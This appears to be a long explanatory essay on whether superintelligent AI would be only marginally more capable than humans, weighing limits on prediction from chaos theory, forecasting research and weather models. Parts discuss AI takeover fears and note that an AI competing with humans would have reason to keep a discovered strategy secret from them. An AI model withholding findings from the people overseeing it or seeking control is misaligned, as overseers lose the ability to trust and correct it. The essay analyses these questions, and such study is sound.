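# Could superintelligent machines be only marginally more capable than humans? Limits on prediction and planning, and what they imply

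## What would "only marginally more capable than humans" mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of humans, across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people who write about it assume it would far outperform humans at almost anything it tried, including long-range strategy. Some researchers doubt the claim about strategy because they think the world is too unpredictable for anyone to plan well over many years. In their view, a machine that thinks far better than people would still plan only a little better.

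People who disagree about this often have different comparisons in mind. Suppose two firms compete in the same industry for ten years, one run by a human chief executive and the other by an AI system with no human above it. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use a contest much like this as a thought experiment in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). Luck would play a large part in any single contest, so the AI's advantage is how much more often it would win over many contests. An AI that wins 55 contests in 100 has a marginal advantage over its human rival, and one that wins 99 has an enormous advantage.

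### What counts as a superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in almost every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. His later book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on work that splits into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

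In the AI-run firm, speed might mean working through a month of board papers during a phone call. The collective form might mean ten thousand copies of the system, each serving one customer. Quality is harder to picture because it would involve noticing something about the market that no human board would find, however long it met. Barak and Edelman compare speed to a processor's clock rate and the collective form to parallel computing. They complain that nobody has defined quality well.

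If a superintelligence must by definition beat humans by a wide margin at everything, then a marginally superior one is a contradiction in terms. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) avoids this problem by defining the machine through its resources. It has arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, and only the laws of physics constrain it. This definition leaves open how well the machine would perform at a given task.

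In *Superintelligent* (2016), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ranks performance in each domain on a scale. Optimal play is the highest level, and nobody can improve on it. The next level is "strongly superhuman", which means better than all humans by a significant margin, followed by "weakly superhuman", which means better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time. A superintelligence must be either strongly superhuman or optimal in every domain, so a machine could qualify even though a human can draw with it at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). "Weakly superhuman" is a fair reading of "only marginally more capable". The dispute is then about whether even the best possible player would be only weakly superhuman at running a firm for ten years.

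### Headroom, and two reasons for having little of it

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Heninger and Johnson point out that it can be small for two opposite reasons. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are so easy that humans already do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that nobody can do them well. Their example is detailed weather forecasting more than about ten days ahead, where the big simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

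Nobody thinks running a firm is as easy as noughts and crosses, so anyone who says strategy has little headroom must mean that it has a low ceiling. Their reason is that strategy requires foresight.

Irreducible error is the forecasting error that remains however able the forecaster, because the outcome is partly random or unknowable. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out today, the chance that a third company launches a cheaper product next year is 70%. Forecasters often grade themselves by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. If the real chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

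p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. No amount of intelligence lowers it. The second term is the forecaster's own mistake, the only part that a better forecaster can remove. A human chief executive who puts the chance at 60% has an expected score of 0.22. A perfect forecaster, who says 70%, has 0.21, so the most that anyone could improve on the executive's expected score for this question is 0.01.

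In real life, nobody can observe *p*. A forecaster may do badly because the event was unknowable or because they missed something knowable, and we can't tell which from a single outcome.

The prediction horizon is how far ahead a detailed forecast can still beat a base rate, the frequency with which such things usually happen. Both firms can usefully forecast next quarter's sales, but they may know little about the competitor they will face in year nine except how often new competitors usually appear.

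The planning horizon is how far ahead, in steps or time, an agent looks when it chooses an action. It can be longer or shorter than the prediction horizon. For example, a firm that can predict only two years ahead may still sign a twenty-year lease on a factory. Another firm may plan only for the next quarter even though it could predict five years ahead.

### Better than whom?

There is no single human level to measure machines against. People differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, as Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* notes, and a machine's strengths may not go together the way a person's do. Writers have mostly used three standards of comparison.

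The oldest yardstick is the best individual human. Bostrom uses it in his definition of superintelligence. He doesn't count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences because they are not intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also compare AI with the smartest individual humans in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a web page that accompanies their book on AI risk. In the example, this means comparing the AI with the rival chief executive working without staff.

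A large organisation is much harder to outperform. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to finish in a tenth of the time or less. They allow the experts only the technology available in 2010, because experts with newer technology might first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem.

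That loophole leads to the third yardstick, AI-assisted humans, who use AI tools but set the goals and strategy themselves. Barak and Edelman consider this the relevant comparison for any contest over control. The human chief executive in their thought experiment has AI engineers and advisers, so the AI-run firm gains no advantage from writing better software than humans can, because its rival has the same software. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the same comparison in a policy report that warned of systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI assistance, according to a news item by Tiwari (2026), *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*.

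A philosophical argument also supports this yardstick. Jaegle and a co-author (2022) argue that the capacity to perform tasks belongs to an agent together with its context, which includes its tools, its language and the other agents around it. Changing the context usually changes the performance. On that view, the first comparison is artificial, since no firm would employ a chief executive who worked unaided.

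AI already gives people considerable help. By late 2026 AI systems solve open problems in mathematics, translate very large programs between programming languages, find large numbers of security flaws, and come close to the best humans at forecasting world events. Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among their practical weaknesses. Many of the strengths are in tasks whose results people can quickly and easily judge right or wrong, whereas a ten-year corporate strategy is among the hardest things to check. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) warns against inferring broad capacity from excellence at one type of task, so mathematical proofs alone are weak evidence that AI can produce a good corporate strategy.

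Whether a machine counts as "only marginally more capable than humans" can depend on which humans it is compared with. It might far outperform any individual executive and comfortably beat an unaided corporation, yet have only a slight edge over a corporation that uses similar machines as advisers. That edge would be mostly speed, plus any plans that an AI could find but could not explain to humans well enough to justify trusting them. The claim that superintelligence would be only marginally more capable is much easier to defend when the comparison is with AI-assisted humans than with individuals or unaided corporations, so its defenders should say which comparison they mean.

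### Better at what?

The size of the gap depends on the measure as much as on the opponent. One can compare the two firms by the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their decisions or their power to change the world, and the gap can be small on one measure and large on another.

In the earlier forecast about the cheaper product, the human chief executive says 60%, the AI says 70%, and 70% is right, so the gap in expected Brier score is 0.01. How much money that gap is worth depends on the decision. Suppose each firm can build a defensive production line for $65 million, which saves it $100 million if the product appears and nothing otherwise. At 60% the expected saving is $60 million, so the human declines. At 70% it is $70 million, so the AI builds and comes out $5 million ahead on average. If the line cost $50 million, both firms would build it and the better forecast would be worth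 nothing. If every sum in the first case were a hundred times larger, the better forecast would be worth $500 million.

So a table of forecasting scores cannot by itself show whether an advantage is marginal. That also depends on how often the two forecasts would lead to different decisions, and how much money is at stake when they do.

An AI with excellent judgement may still have little power, because it lacks capital or because a regulator blocks its merger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much weight on such limits. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and in a guide to the framework they argue that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems, where no improvement in technical design can remove them. Conversely, the AI-run firm might forecast no better than its rival and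 still overwhelm it by designing products in a tenth of the time.

Some definitions of intelligence include power. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts one in which intelligence is an agent's power to shape the world to its preferences, across many domains, divided by the resources it uses. Two firms with equal influence on their industry would then differ in intelligence if one needed far more computation to gain that influence. This is a reasonable measure of efficiency but a poor guide to which firm survives, because a firm can outcompete its rivals while using resources inefficiently.

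### The argument in five steps

The case for a marginal advantage has four premises and a conclusion. Individual authors may not hold all of them in exactly this form.

1. *Prediction has a ceiling.* Beyond some horizon no forecaster, however able, beats the base rate. This would be false if more data and more computation kept extending useful forecasts without limit.
2. *Humans are near the ceiling.* The best human forecasters already capture most of what anyone could foresee about markets, rivals and politics. This would be false if some forecaster with access to the same information scored far better than they do.
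3. *Planning is only as good as prediction.* An agent cannot choose well among long-range plans if it cannot tell where they lead. This would be false if an agent could reach distant goals through feedback, by observing the result of each action and correcting the next one, or by choosing actions that work out tolerably in most futures.
4. *Power depends on planning.* Whoever plans no better over the long run gains no great influence over the world. This would be false if faster work, cheaper labour or better technology brought power to an agent with ordinary long-range plans.
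5. *So the advantage is small.* A superintelligence would do only slightly better than humans in a long contest such as the one between the two firms. This could be false even with all four premises true, if an edge that is small in each decision grew large over thousands of decisions.

Step 1 is the best supported of the five steps, but it proves very little by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) treats it as beyond dispute that even the best possible forecaster would get some questions wrong, and that the limit lies at least a fraction of a percent above current performance. The size of the remaining gap is debatable, and step 2 addresses it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) likewise grants "very real limits to prediction" but concludes that AI could still improve substantially on humans. Both can be true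 because the limits may be far above human performance.

Steps 3 and 4 get less attention, perhaps because they sound like common sense. Heninger and Johnson cover both in a single sentence, saying that without better predictions, and plans based on them, intelligence becomes "much less useful". But these two steps connect a fact about forecasts to a claim about power. If they fail, the human-run firm could forecast as well as its rival and still lose.

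A failed step would not show that the advantage is large, either. Human forecasters might be far below the ceiling, and the AI-run firm might still gain little from its better forecasts because customers were loyal or the courts were slow.

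## Why do some researchers think limits on prediction cap AI's advantage?

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made an early version of the argument in his 2016 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He complained that the book left hardly any room for uncertainty, so its machines pursue distant goals as if they knew where every action would lead. He thought the limit probably lay far above human intelligence. Barak and Edelman, Heninger and Johnson, and Narayanan and Kapoor have since made related arguments. The arguments start from different premises, and not all of them support the claim that a superintelligence would be only marginally better than people.

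### Why more computing power would stop helping

Lawrence argues that nobody could simulate a society exactly, because the complexity of the task grows exponentially as the simulation runs forward. Any forecaster, human or machine, therefore has to use a simplified model. The model differs from the real world in ways the forecaster doesn't know, and the resulting errors build up with every step into the future. In the central passage, which Kaj Sotala quotes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Lawrence writes that beyond some point things become "too misty to compute any more", and that extra computing power doesn't help because uncertainty dominates.

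Lawrence compares this with machine tools. Engineers used tools to make more precise tools and soon surpassed the precision of any human hand, but they will never machine a part to infinite precision. He expects intelligence to level off in a similar way.

The same passage contains a weaker claim, that reducing the uncertainty takes exponentially more computation. If so, the prediction horizon can still be extended, whereas it would be fixed if extra computation were useless. Suppose each additional month of useful foresight requires ten times as much computation. A machine with a million times its rival's computing power could then predict six months further ahead. That is a small gain for so much more computing power, but six months' warning would be very valuable in some industries.

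Lawrence argued that the intelligent response to an uncertain future is often to wait. He took the idea of suspended judgement from the Greek sceptic Aenesidemus, and noted that the mathematics of control under uncertainty supports a similar policy of waiting while that brings in useful information and acting when time runs short. A machine that pressed on towards a distant goal regardless would show poor judgement. This is a fair criticism of the overconfident machine he found in Bostrom's book, but it doesn't establish how much better than a human a suitably cautious machine would be. Lawrence pointed out that machines were already far ahead of people at predicting the weather. He disagreed with Bostrom mainly about how unimaginable the results of going further would be.

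Lawrence has since looked for firmer foundations. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) returns to an intellect imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1814, which foresees everything because it knows every force and the position of every particle. Such an intellect would need the laws of nature, the data and the computing power. Lawrence asks whether proving that any of these is irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can replace it, would amount to an impossibility theorem, and says he doesn't know. Two months later, *Information, Energy and Intelligence* (Lawrence, 2026) compared the promises of superintelligence in 2025 with the promises of perpetual-motion cars in 1925 and asked whether the same kind of impossibility applied. Physicists can rule out perpetual motion because they have the second law of thermodynamics, and Lawrence is still looking for an equivalent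 law for intelligence.

Heninger and Johnson also answer Laplace, and they have a proof for some cases. Their argument is based on chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially with time. Laplace's intellect has perfect data, but a real forecaster has excellent data at best, and in a chaotic system those data stop being useful after a finite time. Better instruments and more careful calculation can remove some of the uncertainty, but even a very intelligent forecaster would be left with the part that comes from thermal noise and quantum effects.

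Heninger and Johnson say that many tasks undoubtedly still have plenty of room for improvement, and that chaos doesn't make intelligence useless. Even when nobody can predict what a chaotic system will do, it is often possible to predict how frequently it will do various things. A superintelligence might be better at this than we are, and it might also find patterns that we have missed. Prediction is harder for systems whose long-run frequencies themselves change unpredictably. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think this probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, but they treat the question of whether the brain as a whole is chaotic as unsolved.

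One commenter on the essay objected that it combined two separate questions. They imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI would not be omniscient, but it would certainly show that machines could be more capable than humans. The objection seems right, and it would apply equally to the theorem Lawrence is looking for. Even with a proof that no machine can foresee everything, we would know almost nothing about how large a machine's lead over humans could be.

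### Where a better forecaster would have an edge

Barak and Edelman try to gauge how large AI's advantage could be by sketching a graph of the ability a forecaster needs, at each time horizon, to do about as well as anyone could. The required ability rises at first, because more distant events take more skill and data to predict. But many real systems have a finite prediction horizon, beyond which a simple rule of thumb works as well as any other method and takes only modest skill to use. Great intelligence should therefore help most with predictions at intermediate time horizons.

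Weather forecasting follows this pattern, since climate averages predict better than large simulations once the forecast reaches far enough ahead. Barak and Edelman also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies superforecasters, people with a tested record of forecasting world events far better than most. Tetlock advises aspiring forecasters to skip questions that are very easy or nearly impossible to predict, and to work on the ones in between. Barak and Edelman's argument requires only that small differences now can lead to large differences later. They don't claim that companies and countries meet the formal definition of a chaotic system.

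Barak and Edelman then divide work by whether its goals are short-term or long-term. Work with a short-term goal produces something others can judge on its merits, such as a piece of software, a bridge design or a selection of shares to hold for a week. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Work with a long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over ten years, produces a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has played out. They expect AI to be extremely useful for short-term work, but they expect an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

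Barak and Edelman compare AI with AI-assisted humans because they are arguing against the fear that AI systems will take control from humans. To take control, an AI with long-term goals would have to outclass people who use other powerful AI systems for short-term work, such as writing code and defending computer networks. Governments and companies can use whatever tools they like, unlike a chess champion, who may not consult a computer during a match. Barak and Edelman also expect much of what a long-range planner discovers to be available to its rivals, because checking an idea is usually easier than finding it. For example, quantum mechanics took humanity thousands of years to discover, but universities now teach it to undergraduates.

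Chess also provides an awkward precedent, which Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the arrival of AlphaZero, a much stronger program, presumably because the human would now add nothing. If corporate strategy went the same way, an "AI-assisted" chief executive would only approve the machine's recommendations. Barak and Edelman think strategy is different because its time horizon is so long. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the shape of their graph, which they call a cartoon.

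Barak and Edelman give a good reason to think that a machine's edge eventually disappears as forecasts reach further ahead. But even if their graph has the right shape, it doesn't show how much further ahead a machine could predict than humans can. The required ability drops where nobody can predict any further, which may be well beyond the point where humans have to give up. Suppose the best human executives can usefully forecast their industry two years ahead, and the best possible forecaster could do it five years ahead. From the sixth year on, both would have to rely on base rates, and the machine would have no edge. It would still have three years of foresight that its rivals lacked, which is long enough to build a factory or buy up a supplier.

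### Are most tasks unlike chess?

Narayanan and Kapoor address that gap by predicting that humans are already close to the limit in some important areas. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that people have drawn the wrong lessons about superintelligence from games. Machines are far better than humans at chess because it rewards long, fast sequences of calculation, and humans calculate slowly. Few real tasks reward this kind of calculation. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system.

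They offer two test cases. One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially when those humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The other is persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In both, they think the irreducible error is high and human performance is near the limit it sets.

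In slides for a World Bank talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds:

- *Computational limits*, with chess as the example. A player who calculates faster finds better moves.
- *Intrinsic limits*, with writing as the example. He presumably means that no amount of calculation would produce an essay vastly better than the best that people have written.
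- *Knowledge limits*, with medical research as the example. Nobody can deduce how a new drug affects patients from an armchair, so somebody has to run the trial.

More computation helps most with limits of the first kind, and Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess. The distinction is useful, although many tasks will involve both kinds of limit. A drug company needs trials, but it also has to choose which of a million molecules to test, and that choice looks much more like chess.

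The prediction about forecasting is unusually concrete for this debate, but not fully precise. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much slack to allow for well-known minor human weaknesses like poor calibration, such as giving 90% to things that happen only 80% of the time. Recent results don't settle whether the prediction is right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI systems are now about level with superforecasters on that test. We would expect this if both had reached the limit of what can be predicted, but also if the AI systems were still improving and on their way to surpassing the superforecasters.

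### Does a limit put humans near it?

Sotala accepts Lawrence's premises that the number of possibilities grows exponentially with how far ahead one looks and that noise accumulates, but he argues that neither implies humans are particularly close to the limit.

One might argue that humans are already near the limit of predictive ability because experts do so badly at long-range political forecasting. In a long study by Tetlock, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, concluded that such forecasting is impossible. In their example, the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

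But experts can also do badly because they never find out when they are wrong. Sotala describes a 1992 comparison of professions by James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and chess masters were among those who performed well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts were among those who performed badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts may face a new kind of problem each time and often never learn the answer.

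The intelligence analysts' record suggests that poor feedback was at least part of the reason they predicted badly. Superforecasters without special expertise later did better than professional analysts who had access to classified information. The questions were mostly about events months ahead, so this doesn't refute Kahneman and Klein on longer-range forecasts. But it shows that a profession can perform badly for years at something other people could do better, so poor human performance is weak evidence of a limit on prediction.

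The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and his colleagues, also disputes the claim that humans already perform close to the limit. It argues that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible Brier score (a measure of forecasting accuracy), so it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the limit. It also stresses that human performance has changed over time. If today's best performers can beat those of the past, the earlier record-holders weren't at the limit, and the current ones may not be either. Alexander later made a similar point about forecasting on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In 2010 the scores of professional superforecasters would probably have looked close to the maximum, but a team called Samotsvety has since consistently beaten ordinary superforecasters. Alexander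 puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the top humans at about 70%.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered the 2025 criticism in their guide to AI as Normal Technology. They said their claim that humans are near the limit applied to people with training and tools, not to the unaided brain. People forecast well because of their training and tools, and those tools now include AI, so better AI can improve human forecasts as well as AI's own. The irreducible error can also change, since better opinion polls, for example, make better election forecasts possible. They expect little headroom because they think that forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure and that a well-trained team with relatively simple tools can get nearly all the useful information from the data.

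This answers the argument from evolution, and it gives a possible explanation for the broken records too, since later forecasters may have had better data. But it also changes the prediction. If the irreducible error depends on the data available, it is lower for a forecaster who can find and read more data. An AI that reads the local newspapers of every country every morning would have an advantage over a human team even if it reasoned no better. The team could catch up by using the same AI, but the original prediction was about humans with "simple automated tools", and this AI isn't a simple tool. If humans need a powerful AI forecaster to match another one, the original prediction is wrong, though they may still do well in the contest that Barak and Edelman care about.

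A fairer test of the claim about computational structure would be to give all forecasters the same information and check whether better reasoning still improved their forecasts. If forecasts kept improving well beyond the level of the best human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the structure of forecasting, regardless of any changes in the available data.

Even if they are right about forecasting, that might not prove much about superintelligence in general. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a 2026 reply to Alexander, criticizes him for trusting the trend in AI forecasting too much and for giving Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit if they turn out to be right about irreducible error. The second criticism is reasonable. Elections are one of two examples that Narayanan and Kapoor chose because they expected humans to do well at them, and a ceiling on election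 forecasts would not limit how far AI could surpass humans in engineering or computer security.

The AI Futures Project says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about self-improvement. It expects AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years of 2025, and to become so capable that calculations about what AI can't do will be irrelevant. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. How much self-improvement would matter for forecasting, though, depends on how far humans are from the limit of what can be predicted, and it would hardly matter if they are already near it.

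### Does the world settle down like the weather?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. The standard picture of chaos applies to systems whose possible states stay within bounds. In many of these, the probability of finding the system in any given state eventually settles to a fixed value, wherever the system started, so knowing the starting point no longer helps with prediction. The weather is roughly like this. If we ignore slow changes in the climate, the best forecast for a March day ten years from now is the historical record for March.

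Kosoy objects that resources and technology have no upper bound on any scale that matters here. Economic output and technology have kept growing over long periods, and so far they haven't settled into a fixed distribution. This affects whether an early advantage can last. A warm afternoon this March won't affect the average March temperature ten years from now, but a firm that builds a factory this March may still own it then, along with a second factory bought with the profits from the first.

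Barak replied that one can split the future into two components. One, which includes long-run growth, keeps changing but is predictable, and a fairly simple baseline approximates it best. The other is chaotic and amounts to noise in the long run. Highly complex forecasting rules are generally more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so over long horizons the simple baseline should provide most of the accuracy anyone can achieve. He cited theorems from the analysis of Boolean functions, which are rules that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer.

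A small example shows the effect. Take 101 yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no, and suppose a forecaster independently gets each one wrong with a probability of 1%. If the outcome depends on which answer is in the majority, the forecaster will call it correctly about 94% of the time, because a few errors rarely change the majority. If it depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even, a single error reverses the answer. The chance of a correct call is then

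½ + ½ × (1 − 2 × 0.01)^101 ≈ 0.56

which is only a little better than tossing a coin. An elaborate plan that works only if dozens of separate guesses all come out right is in a similar position. This is a good reason to distrust long, intricate schemes, and it applies to a superintelligence as much as to anyone else.

This is a weaker reason to think that humans already have the best simple rules, because a rule can be simple to use but very hard to discover. Heninger and Johnson say that the patterns in complicated chaos are hard to find and that a superintelligence might find some that humans have missed. Barak could answer that humans could use such a rule once they had it, just as students use quantum mechanics. But that would protect AI-assisted humans only if the AI that found the rule shared it with them, and an AI competing against them would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

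Barak's answer also addresses only part of Kosoy's objection. A simple growth trend may predict the size of the world economy in twenty years about as well as anything can, but it doesn't predict how much of that economy any one firm will own. A firm that gains resources early can use them to gain more.

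## How far ahead can any intelligence predict a chaotic system?

The prediction horizon of a chaotic system depends on how large the forecaster's initial error is, how fast it grows, and how much error the forecaster can tolerate. In the simplest kind of chaos, a short formula gives the horizon from these three quantities.

Let δ be the initial error and λ the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time *t* the error is roughly

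δ × e^(λt)

The forecast stops being useful at the time *T* when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ × e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose a weather service knows today's temperatures to within 0.1°C, can tolerate an error of 3.2°C, and finds that errors double every two days (so λ is about 0.35 per day). The error has to double five times to get from 0.1 to 3.2, so the horizon is ten days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would allow about ten more doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024, and so extend the horizon by about twenty days. A further thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty days.

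Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. They note that weather forecasts seem to have improved at a steady rate, and guess that exponentially growing computing power has been offsetting an exponentially harder problem.

The formula sets no absolute limit. A forecaster who kept shrinking δ would keep extending *T*, though slowly, until the random motion of molecules and quantum effects interfered. With these numbers, a superintelligence with far better instruments might predict some weeks further ahead. It would gain much more time in a slower system, such as the orbits of the planets, which are also chaotic but in which errors take millions of years to matter.

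### Errors that grow faster when they are smaller

The formula assumes that all errors grow at the same rate. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in the atmosphere don't, and that the prediction horizon may therefore stay finite no matter how small the initial error is.

In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024), the physicist Tim Palmer describes a storm system a thousand kilometres across that contains clouds, which in turn contain small eddies. Errors about the storm system double about every three days, errors about individual clouds double faster, and errors about the eddies double faster still. Errors at each scale spread to the next one up, so a forecaster who removes the large errors still has to contend with small, fast-growing ones.

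Palmer imagines a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes removes some error, but the remaining errors are on a smaller scale. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of the original seven days. The next halving adds a quarter, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the range. That limit depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each halving adds a fraction *r* of the previous gain, the limit is 7/(1 − r) days, so it would be 21 days if *r* were two thirds.

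This limit is much stricter than the one ordinary chaos imposes. In Lorenz's better-known 1963 model, which has only three equations and a single scale of motion, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as desired if the initial error is small enough. Palmer calls the 1969 result the "real butterfly effect" to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

The initial error can't be zero in practice, because molecules jostle at random. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) tested whether this jostling, called thermal noise, could make a turbulent flow unpredictable by itself. They used a simplified model of turbulence because the full equations would have taken too much computing power. Thermal noise made the flow unpredictable at ever larger scales, and the time this took hardly depended on the strength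 of the noise. With their figures for the lowest layer of the atmosphere, an eddy the size of a coffee mug becomes unpredictable in the model after about two seconds, and one a kilometre across after about 17 minutes.

It is less certain that real fluids behave this way. Bandak and colleagues treat the question as open, and Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the finite limit follows rigorously from the equations of fluid motion. Durran and Gingrich (2014) also raise a practical objection. They found that in sets of forecasts for two winter storms, errors in the largest features dominated. They suggest that such forecasts often fail because the large-scale data are slightly wrong, and that errors spreading up from the smallest scales are only part of the problem.

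### How far weather forecasts reach

Textbooks put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this number to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, although Lorenz usually gets the credit. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. More realistic models have since extended the limit slightly. In simulations that start with two almost identical atmospheres, the differences between them level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

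Real forecasts don't reach that far. Meteorologists commonly count a forecast as useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average stays above 0.6. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangu-Weather, a leading machine-learning model, is useful for 9.3 days by that test. That figure is for the large-scale pressure pattern about five kilometres up, which is easier to predict than rain in a particular town.

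Machine learning has made weather forecasts somewhat better and much faster to produce. Models trained on about forty years of past weather beat the best physics-based models on many measures for up to ten days ahead. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*). But they have not made detailed forecasts useful months ahead. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year and found three types of failure: some models became unstable, some drifted away from a realistic climate, and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

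Weather forecasts can still improve, because the errors in today's starting data are so large that the fast growth of tiny errors hardly matters yet. Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* cites an estimate that this growth would start to dominate once the errors in the starting data fell to about a tenth of their present size. A 2019 study cited by Vonich and Hakim found that a tenfold reduction would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. A machine with better instruments and methods could plausibly forecast most of a week further ahead than we can now before Lorenz's problem prevented further gains.

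### Could the limit be a month?

Vonich and Hakim tested whether the two-week limit is real using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model that lets researchers calculate how each small change in the starting state would change the forecast. They made a forecast for a period in 2020, compared it with the weather that actually occurred, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in the starting data.

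Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states of weather forecasts to fit the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times, this reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. For a smaller set of 61, adjusted using 32 days of known weather, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting states required knowing the future weather. But Vonich and Hakim argued that if such starting states exist, the atmosphere must be predictable at large scales for at least that long.

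They also gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. At four days, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. The two reductions should have been about equal if the adjustments had only corrected bad data. Part of the gap has technical causes (for example, Pangu-Weather can't use all the information in the adjusted states), but part of it probably arose because the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

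A later experiment made this worry more serious. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the known weather. Adding 1,536 adjustable numbers, equal to about 0.004% of the model's parameters, reduced the ten-day error by 71%. Adding about 90,000 reduced it by 86%, roughly as much as adjusting the starting state had.

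They then repeated the adjustment of starting states, but kept a change only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's improvement from the starting state alone dropped from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%.

If changing the model can fit past weather as well as correcting the data can, a good fit doesn't show that the data were the problem. It may not even show that the atmosphere was predictable, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit one particular sequence of weather without capturing anything general. Vonich and Hakim now say the risk of overfitting makes them less sure of their 30-day interpretation. The limit could still be about a month, but these experiments are only weak evidence for that.

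### Do the models contain the butterfly effect?

A model in which tiny errors don't grow quickly will make the future look more predictable than it is, and most machine-learning weather models seem to have this fault.

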